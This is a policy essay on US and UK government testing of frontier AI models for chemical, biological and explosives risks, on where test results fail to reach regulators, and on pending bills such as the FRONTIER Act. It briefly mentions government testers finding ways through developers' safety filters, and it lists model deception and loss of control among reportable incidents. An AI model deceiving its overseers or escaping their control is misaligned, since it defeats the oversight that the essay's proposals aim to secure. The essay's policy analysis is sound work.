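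Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke to Axios for another *Scoop* (2026). They said the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. Officials from several offices would take part. They encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version planned for release. Testers would then see nearly the same model as the public, but the company would have less time to fix any problems they found.

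"National security risks" is broader than "cyber capabilities" and could include chemical and biological weapons. If officials read it that way, the framework partly fills the gap in the order. But the classified benchmark would still measure only hacking, and a company outside the briefings cannot find out how the government interprets the phrase.

The framework leaves out open models. On the day that developers learned of the exclusion, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to become the world's preferred choice (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). Officials may have excluded open models because they feared that even voluntary tests would slow adoption. The exclusion is hard to defend for weapons risks, because an open release cannot be withdrawn.

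Pressure to publish the framework has grown, apparently without much effect. A lawsuit against federal agencies followed in early September, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy is among the framework's critics, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the text was still private. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models" but did not name the companies taking part.

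### The routes compared

| | CAISI | AISI | Nuclear laboratories | Framework under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what testers get | The developer, under its agreement | The developer | The developer and the Energy Department together | The NSA decides which models are covered; the developer decides whether to hand one over |
| Unsafeguarded version | Frequently | In some tests | Not public | Not required by the order |
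| Time allowed | No published limit | No published limit | No published limit; the work with Anthropic took more than a year | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who receives the results | The developer and officials, including other agencies | The developer and British officials; the public gets selected findings | Cleared officials, and the developer as far as secrecy allows | Officials from several offices; the developer "as appropriate" |
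| After a bad result | Advice to the developer | Advice to the developer | Help with building a safeguard | No set procedure in the order, and no power to license |

### What testers have changed

Government testing has had its clearest effects on safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described the two institutes' work with them. CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and the company fixed them within one business day. AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led OpenAI to make engineering changes or retrain the filters. Anthropic restructured part of its own filter system after government testers found a way through it.

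These results are worthwhile, and voluntary testing probably helped produce them, because a company has less reason to hide a weak filter from a tester who can't fine it. But every one of these fixes cost little compared with holding back a product. No published account appears to show CAISI or AISI delaying a release because of what a model could do in chemistry or biology. A company's interests and the public's are most likely to differ over whether to delay a release.

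The American government has blocked models, but apparently not because of its own testing. While Fall ran CAISI, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, and concludes that the evaluations had little effect on it. The government can evidently stop a model without a licensing system, but it has no procedure that connects test results to the decision. A model might therefore stay on sale despite alarming chemistry results, or be blocked because powerful people oppose it.

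Hare's complaint that the testing happens out of sight is therefore only partly right. Officials in two countries see much of it, at least from the companies that have signed agreements, but the American public sees less than it did a year ago.

In Case A, CAISI or AISI may well test the company's model for chemical risks before release, but neither can require the company to hand over the model or block its release. CAISI's remit also formally covers explosives. In Case B, the June framework excludes the university's genome model because it is open. In Case C, the firm has no agreement with any tester, and its molecule generator has none of the hacking ability that would interest the NSA.

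## Where test results stop before they reach a regulator

Suppose the company in Case A decides in September to test how much its next model could help with chemical weapons and explosives, and hopes to release the model in December. In those three months its staff choose the tests, run them on an internal version, perhaps hire an outside firm, write up the results, remove the sensitive parts, publish a summary and decide whether to release the model. The results could fail to reach a government at any of these steps.

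### Choosing what to test

If nobody runs a test, a regulator has no result to ask for. No American official can order a developer to run a particular weapons test, so developers choose their own, and so far they have mostly chosen biology. Bengio and colleagues found that chemistry had received less attention. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, complain that some companies publish tests on pandemics but don't report whether the same models could help with a chemical or improvised explosive attack. They point out that making a chemical weapon involves quite different technical steps from making a virus, so a reassuring result in virology can't replace a chemistry test.

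Testing also leans towards biology because new studies take so much time and so many people. Hong's laboratory study took eight weeks and Amazon's uplift study needed 527 people. Studies like these are hard to fit in before a launch, so a team in a hurry will use existing question sets, most of which concern biology. Scale AI's chemistry question set, DualChem, was released only at the end of October.

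Companies may also not know what to ask. Bengio and colleagues note that the relevant data is often classified, especially data on governments' use of AI. Hersman and Nelson write that companies lack classified intelligence about who is seeking weapons, while governments lack the companies' knowledge of their models and of suspicious users.

A recent example is GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for life scientists. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests under the heading "Biological and Chemical", and all eight titles concern biology. Medicinal chemistry appears under a separate heading, among the model's beneficial capabilities. OpenAI could evidently measure the model's skill in chemistry, but the headings suggest that it measured how useful that skill was without measuring how dangerous it was.

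### Testing a model that only staff can use

Developers use new models themselves before they sell them. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to *Section 1*, part of an online guide to the model's system card. The guide's *Overview* dates the card to 7 April, so staff were working with the model for six weeks before the public had any report on it.

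The main reporting duties in California and the EU begin at release. So if the company in Case A gets an alarming chemistry result in September, it can lawfully withhold the result until December, or permanently if it cancels the release.

Yet a government could best use the result during those months, and much of that time has passed by December. If it had the result earlier, it could warn chemical suppliers or ask whether the company is protecting the model well enough against theft.

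Companies have begun to write about this period voluntarily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on its coverage of unreleased models, and one of its headings refers to a system only as "Model 2". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal use. These sections are useful, but each company decides what to include and when to publish.

### Hiring an outside tester

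SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models for developers, has published an unusually clear timetable of one such test. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October and received preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November and sent OpenAI its final report on Friday 13 November. OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December.

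SecureBio's testing was worthwhile. SecureBio chose its own methods and had access to a version of the model without any biological safeguards. It found that an early version refused only about 2% of requests on one hazardous biology task when run without OpenAI's separate filters. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

The published timetable doesn't include a step at which a government received the findings, though OpenAI may have shared them under its agreements with CAISI and AISI. An official who relied on public sources would have learned of the weakness 15 days after the release. The delay did little harm because OpenAI had already fixed the weakness, but SecureBio could not have made it do so. SecureBio writes in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of the testing, and that they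 have no obligation to act on what testers find. SecureBio also tests only biology, so the company in Case A would need someone else for chemistry and explosives.

Outside testing can also split the record between two organisations. When SecureBio runs private tests for developers, it withholds the answers and reports only summary statistics so that they can't train their models to pass. This is good practice, but a regulator who obtained a developer's whole file would still not have the complete test. Under Article 91, the EU AI Office can demand documents from the developer, but not from the firm the developer hired.

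### Testing without an invitation

An independent researcher could test what the company leaves out, but would face legal risks that a contractor mostly avoids.

The companies' usage policies ban requests for help with weapons, so a researcher who asks dangerous questions without the company's permission may lose the account and could face a claim for breach of contract. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy is about flaws in computer security, and a model's knowledge of chemistry isn't clearly such a flaw. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who keep within certain limits, but this promise doesn't bind prosecutors.

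Other rules concern the model's answers. In the United States, detailed advice on a listed chemical could be controlled technology that the researcher may not show to a foreign colleague, and an answer about nuclear weapon design could be classified. In Britain, the researcher would need a reasonable excuse for collecting information useful to a terrorist. The treaty bans matter mainly if the researcher tries out a model's chemical advice, which is the surest way to learn whether it is right.

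Careful academics seem unlikely to be prosecuted, but they have to judge that risk without the lawyers and government contacts that a large developer has, and may reasonably decide to study something else. Bengio and colleagues report that legal barriers and treaty obligations make it hard to study whether toxins designed by AI would work. Regulators therefore seldom have independent results to compare with the developer's own.

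### Recording the result

An authority may receive a test result and still be unable to use it because it lacks a baseline for comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a virology test, according to SecureBio. The baseline for human experts was 21.6%, and without that figure the model's score could look mediocre.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological question sets, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test relates to, how the team built and marked it, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared it with, and how they interpreted the result. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. Some criteria are alternatives,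 such as those for human and automated marking, so a typical test would need to meet 22 or 23.

Three of the criteria would be especially useful to a regulator:

- **The score that would cause concern.** The company should state which results would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it decided this before running the test. In the standard's own example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skill, because novices with a science degree score 60%. A higher score means only that more testing is necessary.
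- **The safeguards that were switched on.** Otherwise a low score could mean either that the model didn't know the answer or that it refused to give it.
- **The time before release.** The company should state how long its staff had to consider the results, and a related criterion asks about any notable disagreements.

The standard grades the report, not the test, so a company could score full marks for honestly describing a poor test. It is also meant for question sets and only partly suits expert panels and uplift studies. This limitation matters for chemistry because Anthropic's September assessment relied on expert panels.

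*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. Each report contained useful details that the other two lacked, but all three were weak on examples of test material and exact testing conditions. The scoring wasn't fully independent, since Luca Righetti of GovAI was the contact author for both the standard and the comparison, but the criteria are specific enough for others to repeat the scoring.

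Those models are now old, but at least one of the problems remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November system card on an exercise in which teams used the model to develop biological plans. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No plan so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model hadn't crossed the second weapons threshold, but asked what higher number would have changed the company's mind, which an official reading the same passages would also want to know.

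### Redacting it

The best-documented recent case of redaction comes from another field. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Under the study's terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it.

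METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from helping rival developers move faster, a trade-secret reason unrelated to public safety. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

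Readers of a public report can miss the developer's uncertainty. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

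The public sentence may well have been accurate, but it left out the uncertainty, which is often what a regulator most needs to know about. Anthropic's weapons assessments, including the June assessment of Mythos 5, contain plenty of uncertainty.

The comparison is imperfect because research speed is commercially valuable, which gave Anthropic an unusually strong reason to hide the details from rivals. Chemistry results are probably less useful to competitors and more useful to criminals, so a company might redact more of them or fewer. The arrangement with METR was also better than silence, because readers at least know that something is missing. But in both fields, the company decides what to remove.

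### Publishing a summary

The table shows how much Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 devote to each kind of weapon. The page count for OpenAI's biology section comes from *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026).

| | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on biology | About 9 | About 16 |
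| Headings for biology tests or results | 5 | 2, plus one for "additional" assessments |
| Pages on chemistry alone | About 1 | No separate section |
| Headings for chemistry tests or results | 0 | 0 |
| Headings for explosives in the weapons assessment | 0 | 0 |

Counting headings is a crude measure, since a chemistry result could appear under a general heading. Anthropic also did somewhat better in September, when its card for Mythos 5.1 included its chemists' ratings. Ratings from three people are little evidence, but more than the April headings indicate.

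Readers have more information about the biology tests. Turner quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test used 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Readers can see that the sample is small, but they can't repeat the test because the results are private. In Anthropic's November exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Those figures are easy to understand, but they record participants' impressions, which are weaker evidence than a comparison group would give.

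Companies have disclosed very little about their explosives testing for some time. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared what companies disclosed about their tests. One entry recorded that a company's tests covered CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks), "but no details provided". The company had published no quantitative results, so outsiders could learn only that it had looked at explosives.

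### Whether publication would spread the danger

Companies can reply that details would help an attacker, and they are partly right. A weapons question with a good answer may amount to instructions. A full table of scores could show a malicious user which model to try first. Even describing what worries experts can draw attention to it. Published questions also tend to end up in training data, which spoils the test.

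But this defence covers only some of what companies leave out. Only one of the 28 STREAM criteria requires a sample of the test itself, and a company can meet it with the dangerous parts blacked out. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a few other items may sometimes be sensitive, but it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing the number of questions, the markers' qualifications or how long staff had to consider the results.

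The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, takes a similar view. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that reports on biological question sets include one example question with any hazardous information removed, and that reports on studies with human participants describe the participants' expertise. When Anthropic built its nuclear filter with the weapons laboratories, it announced the filter's accuracy without revealing secrets. If that is possible for nuclear weapons, a company should also be able to say whether it tested a model on explosives and whether it changed anything as a result.

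### Telling a regulator in confidence

Most arguments for keeping test results secret are arguments against publishing them, since attackers and business rivals could then read them. A company can give the results to a regulator without publishing them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as AISI, and publish a statement from that body. The public would then know that someone competent had read the omitted details.

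The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires declarations that can contain information useful to a chemical company's competitors, so it includes an annex on protecting confidential information. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect the trade secrets they obtain, and American freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets from release.

METR's experience suggests that reading confidential material is useful. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February Risk Report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and a private supplement that included an internal review. In November, METR's access to the August report let it reach a less reassuring conclusion than the public text suggested. But METR is a nonprofit that works by agreement and can't order a company to do anything.

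One objection to confidential disclosure is that a government office holding every developer's worst results would be an obvious target for spies and hackers. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the most dangerous material on the company's premises instead of taking copies. A harder objection to answer is that a company that must hand over bad results has a reason not to look for them. Confidentiality doesn't solve this problem, because it begins when the company chooses its tests.

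### Deciding on release

By December the company in Case A has its results, and its executives decide what to do. Anthropic likewise made its own decisions on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, it held its finding on the higher weapons threshold "with some uncertainty". It released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model. The card presents this decision, which may have been right, as the company's alone.

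There is little time for anyone else to take part. If a government had received SecureBio's final report on GPT-6.2 Astra when OpenAI did, it would have had one full working day before the release. It would also have needed a specialist to read the report, which is hard to arrange on a budget as small as CAISI's.

The American government has yet to show that it can act carefully as well as quickly. According to SecureBio's essay on the episode, when officials worried about the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic took the model offline worldwide. Commerce later lifted the restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them. SecureBio calls this improvisation and expects it to be more dangerous in biology, where a risky ability is harder to recognise than in hacking. The same is true of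 chemistry, where there are also fewer test results to consult.

In the United States, the officials who test AI models have no power to stop them, and those with that power may not have any chemistry results. The EU's AI Office can in principle both test models and stop them, but its clearest powers begin when a model goes on the market.

In Case A, no law requires an explosives test, so an American authority may have no result to see. The authority can also miss the chemical result, because staff record it before release, when the main reporting duties begin. In Case B, the university has probably never tested its genome model for dangerous capabilities, so there is no result to report. In Case C, the firm keeps its toxicity predictions in its own files, and no regulator routinely asks for them.

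## Proposals to make access and reporting compulsory

American officials can test an unreleased model or see its developer's own results only if the developer agrees. Since September 2025, members of Congress have worked on at least eight bills or drafts that would change this, but none has become law. The idea predates these bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power.

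### Where the bills stand

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, has proposed two versions of compulsory access. The first, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) notes that incident reports would stay voluntary. The bill has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since 21 July, according to Policy Soup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* (2026).

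Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, is stricter. It would set up an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release. Developers would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if a threat was imminent. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The failed request does not end the bill's chances or show how many senators would vote for it.

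On 4 June, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft's most disputed feature, a three-year override of state laws on AI development. In return, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo an audit twice a year, and developers would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. LawAI explains that CAISI would run the audit scheme and private organisations would do the audits.

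The two sponsors replaced the frontier-model part of that draft in July with the FRONTIER Act. They cut the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours and narrowed the override, but dropped the whistleblower protections, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised it again, this time without Obernolte's formal support.

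The newest House plan is the SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. In the Senate, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing scheme, requiring companies to get official approval before releasing an advanced model.

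Senators Cruz, John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. No text had appeared by mid-September, and Hashim and colleagues do not count it among the three serious frontier bills under consideration in December.

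Two other proposals have received less attention. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would have the Energy Department test the most powerful models and would fine uncooperative companies at least $1 million a day (Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025)). The bill has been in committee since September 2025. It deserves more attention because the department already owns the weapons laboratories that helped Anthropic build its nuclear filter. A House Republican's bill from June would require developers to report serious incidents to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

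All of these bills will lapse if the present Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, so sponsors who want government testing may do better by starting again then.

### How the proposals differ

A scheme for compulsory review has to specify who does the testing, which developers it covers, what triggers a review, which version of the model the testers get, how they protect secrets, and whether anyone can stop a release. The table compares the four proposals that differ most on these points. The FRONTIER column follows the July text.

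| | Warner's July bill | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | Senate leaders' draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The NSA's AI Security Center | Private verifiers that hold a Commerce Department licence | Government evaluators inside the company | In dispute |
| Which developers | Anyone releasing a model that is highly capable at seriously risky tasks; no size threshold | Those above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on the richest | Frontier developers | Those with the most advanced models |
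| What triggers a review | Release, 21 days ahead (45 in the September bill) | The calendar, at least every six months, and any major change in risk | Internal use or release | Unsettled |
| What testers get | The model, its weights and the software to run it | Whatever records, staff and systems they reasonably need | Models in use by staff as well as models for sale | Unsettled |
| How secrets are kept | Limits on what researchers may publish | Full report to officials, redacted version to the public | Evaluators work on the company's premises | Unsettled |
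| Power to stop a release | None, but fines of at least $100,000 a day for skipping the review | Emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, by the Commerce Secretary | Yes, subject to challenge in court |
| Weapons named | None in the testing rules | Chemical and biological, but not explosives | None in the sponsors' announcement | Cruz has mentioned biological and nuclear threats |

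The choice of tester matters more for weapons than for most AI risks. An accountant or a software firm can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but few private organisations can recognise a dangerous answer about nerve agents, and some of the knowledge needed is classified. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting a verifier subcontract to specialists while staying responsible for the result. Government testers, as in the SAFE AI Act or Hawley's bill, would solve the problem more directly. It would make sense to use both, with private auditors checking procedures and officials running the weapons tests.

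Warner's July bill is the most ambitious of the proposals on coverage and the least certain. It defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A board at NIST would decide which abilities count. A genome model that could help design a pandemic virus might qualify regardless of its size, which is not the case under any of the state laws. But a university could not be sure whether its model qualified until the board had decided, and the bill would let developers contest the need to register.

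The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It covers only models trained on broad data, designed for general use and above the compute threshold. Its ongoing reviews apply only to "very large" developers, which over the previous three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Congress would have to amend the law to cover small biological models if they turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

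Whether officials learn of a result in time to use it depends on what triggers the requirement. A rule tied to release, like Warner's, would not cover a dangerous model that the company uses internally or shelves. The SAFE AI Act is the best of the four on this point, because evaluators would test models before the company's own staff began using them. The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, though a verifier that reports twice a year could miss a lot between reports.

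Warner's bill is the only one of the four that expressly requires a company to hand over a model's weights. Testers who have the weights can study the model without its safeguards and do not have to rely on the developer to supply a suitable copy. They also risk losing the weights, which are extremely valuable.

None of the four proposals names explosives. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, with cyber weapons added to the CBRN list, so a conventional bomb falls outside it. Warner's bill names no weapons, but its vaguer phrase, a serious risk to "public health or safety", could easily include explosives and so cover more weapons than the FRONTIER Act does.

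### What would happen to a bad chemistry result

The FRONTIER Act's text is detailed enough to show how the Act would apply if the company in Case A were a very large developer and found in September that an unreleased model gives expert help with a chemical weapon.

An alarming test result does not by itself trigger an incident report, because it is not on the Act's list of critical safety incidents. The list covers stolen weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by a model, and harm that has already occurred. It is wider than California's list because loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt.

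The result would instead reach the government through the company's verifier, which can ask for any unredacted record it reasonably needs. If new information shows that an earlier finding of adequate safety no longer holds, the verifier has seven days to send a supplementary report to both the Under Secretary and the company. The company then has seven days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to assess whether that is enough. The Under Secretary must receive the company's plan and the verifier's assessment within 21 days of the company receiving the report. Officials could have the finding, the plan and the assessment in October, two months before the planned release.

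If the verifier thought the risk was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to about 45 days against developing the model, releasing it or even using it internally. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could later go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

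The Act would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out improvised restrictions like the one that took Anthropic's Fable offline, if officials cited such a risk as the reason. An administration might still avoid the procedure by invoking export control or some other ground.

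This is far better than anything in current American law, but it has three weak points. First, the verifier can't report a result it never hears about, and the Act doesn't require the company to run any particular chemistry test. Second, the Act defines an imminent risk only as one that is "present or impending", so lawyers could argue over whether a model due for release in two months qualifies. Third, the Act treats a model as adequately safe if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company could accept a real chance of a chemical attack on the ground that the same model will also speed up medicine.

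The proposals differ in how many of SecureBio's complaints about voluntary testing they would address. Warner's bill would deal with uneven access. The FRONTIER Act would do the same, and would also limit companies' control over the scope of testing and require a written response to the findings. Only the proposals that let officials set binding standards or refuse a release would oblige a company to act on the findings.

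### Whether reviewers could keep up

The 45-day period in Warner's second bill sounds modest until one compares it with the pace of releases. Google released four models in seven weeks this autumn. Four releases have three gaps between them, so the average gap was 49 ÷ 3, or about 16 days. The average number of reviews open at any time is the length of a review divided by the gap between releases:

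45 ÷ 16.3 ≈ 2.8

Reviewers would therefore be reviewing about three Google models at once. If each of the six companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord released models as fast as Google, reviewers would have about 18 models at once.

| Companies releasing at Google's pace | Open at once, 21-day review | Open at once, 30-day review | Open at once, 45-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
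| 3 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 11.0 | 16.5 |

CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 22 specialists at OpenAI's top salary. With 16 or 17 reviews open, that would be 1.3 people per model to cover biology, chemistry, explosives and hacking. The $20 million in the House bill on CAISI would provide 2.7 people per model, and Obernolte's eventual $100 million would provide about 13, which is closer to the size of a team.

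This estimate is deliberately pessimistic. Not all six companies release models as often as Google did this autumn, government salaries are lower, and CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies. Some of the models were probably also closely related. If officials gave one model in every four a full 45-day review and the other three a ten-day check for changes, the average number of reviews open at once would fall from 2.8 to 1.1 per company, and from 16.5 to about 7 for all six. The FRONTIER Act provides a basis for this by requiring the Under Secretary to define which modifications are substantial enough to need a new assessment.

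Under Warner's bills, officials would have access for a fixed time, after which the company could release the model, so an understaffed team would do a worse job. Under a licensing scheme such as the MONITOR Act, understaffing would delay releases. An office able to run five 45-day reviews at once would finish one every nine days, while three companies at Google's pace would submit a model about every five days. The backlog would grow by some 26 models a year. Congress would then face pressure to let models through automatically after a deadline, which would make the licence a formality. A licensing law without a large budget could therefore end up weaker than a well-funded law that only requires access.

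### The main objections

Developers will complain about delay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days after SecureBio first got access, so a 21-day rule counted from then would not have delayed the release. A 45-day rule would have moved it from 17 November to 10 December. If officials had restarted the 45 days when OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, the release would have moved to 21 December, almost five weeks after the actual date.

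A practical rule would start the review period when testers receive a nearly finished model and let the developer fix safeguards without restarting the period. A fixed period delays each model but does not reduce the number a company can release in a year, because the reviews overlap. Waiting five weeks puts a company at a real disadvantage if a rival has just released a better model, though the disadvantage is smaller if the rival has to wait as well. Anthropic has already shown that it can tolerate a six-week delay in training its next model.

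Leaks are a bigger worry under some bills than others. Under Warner's July bill, one agency could hold the weights of every leading American model, and a single theft would be a disaster. The NSA is better at keeping secrets than most organisations, but it has suffered damaging leaks before. Sending the testers to the model, as the SAFE AI Act would with its resident evaluators, would be safer, and officials need the findings of a chemistry test much more than a copy of the model. The FRONTIER Act lets companies impose reasonable security rules on verifiers, exempts their reports from freedom-of-information requests, and limits incident reports to officials who need to see them.

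The shortage of experts is partly due to a shortage of money, which Congress could raise from the companies. To count as a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act, a company must spend an average of at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. Six such companies would spend at least $19.8 billion a year between them, so a $100 million testing budget would be at most about half of one per cent of their AI spending. The Act's fees cover only the cost of its register of developers.

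The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a federal framework that OpenAI proposed, and argues that the framework's severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits depend on methods that "do not yet exist". Money can't supply these methods immediately. In chemistry, for example, DualChem appeared only in October, and explosives have no public equivalent. This is a good reason to let officials update the tests by regulation instead of writing them into a statute, but it doesn't justify waiting, because officials who have no access to unreleased models will struggle to develop methods for testing them.

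Some of the drafts allow long delays. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the act's biggest problem. At this autumn's pace, Google alone would release about 33 models in that time. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once, but until the testing system was running, officials would have little evidence for using it.

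Industry could also capture the reviewers. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would depend on fees from a handful of very rich clients, and one known for harsh reports might struggle to find its next contract. Many of the people qualified to do this work have worked for the developers or would like to. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked for standards set by "the government, not AI companies", and for mandatory, independent audits.

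The FRONTIER Act has several defences against verifiers being captured by their clients. Verifiers would need a licence, the Under Secretary could revoke it if they lost their independence or missed serious problems, and their reports would go to the government and the client at the same time. But the Act would also shield them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, giving them less reason to be careful. Assigning verifiers to companies, instead of letting companies choose them, would be a simple improvement. Government testers don't depend on company fees, but they may hope for a job in industry, and a White House that favours a company could pressure them.

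The override of state laws has probably hurt these bills' chances the most. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Companies want one national rule, and it is wasteful for three states to demand slightly different reports about the same model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act limited the override to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of the audit-policy group AVERI praised the narrower wording in a statement that Capitol Releases carried.

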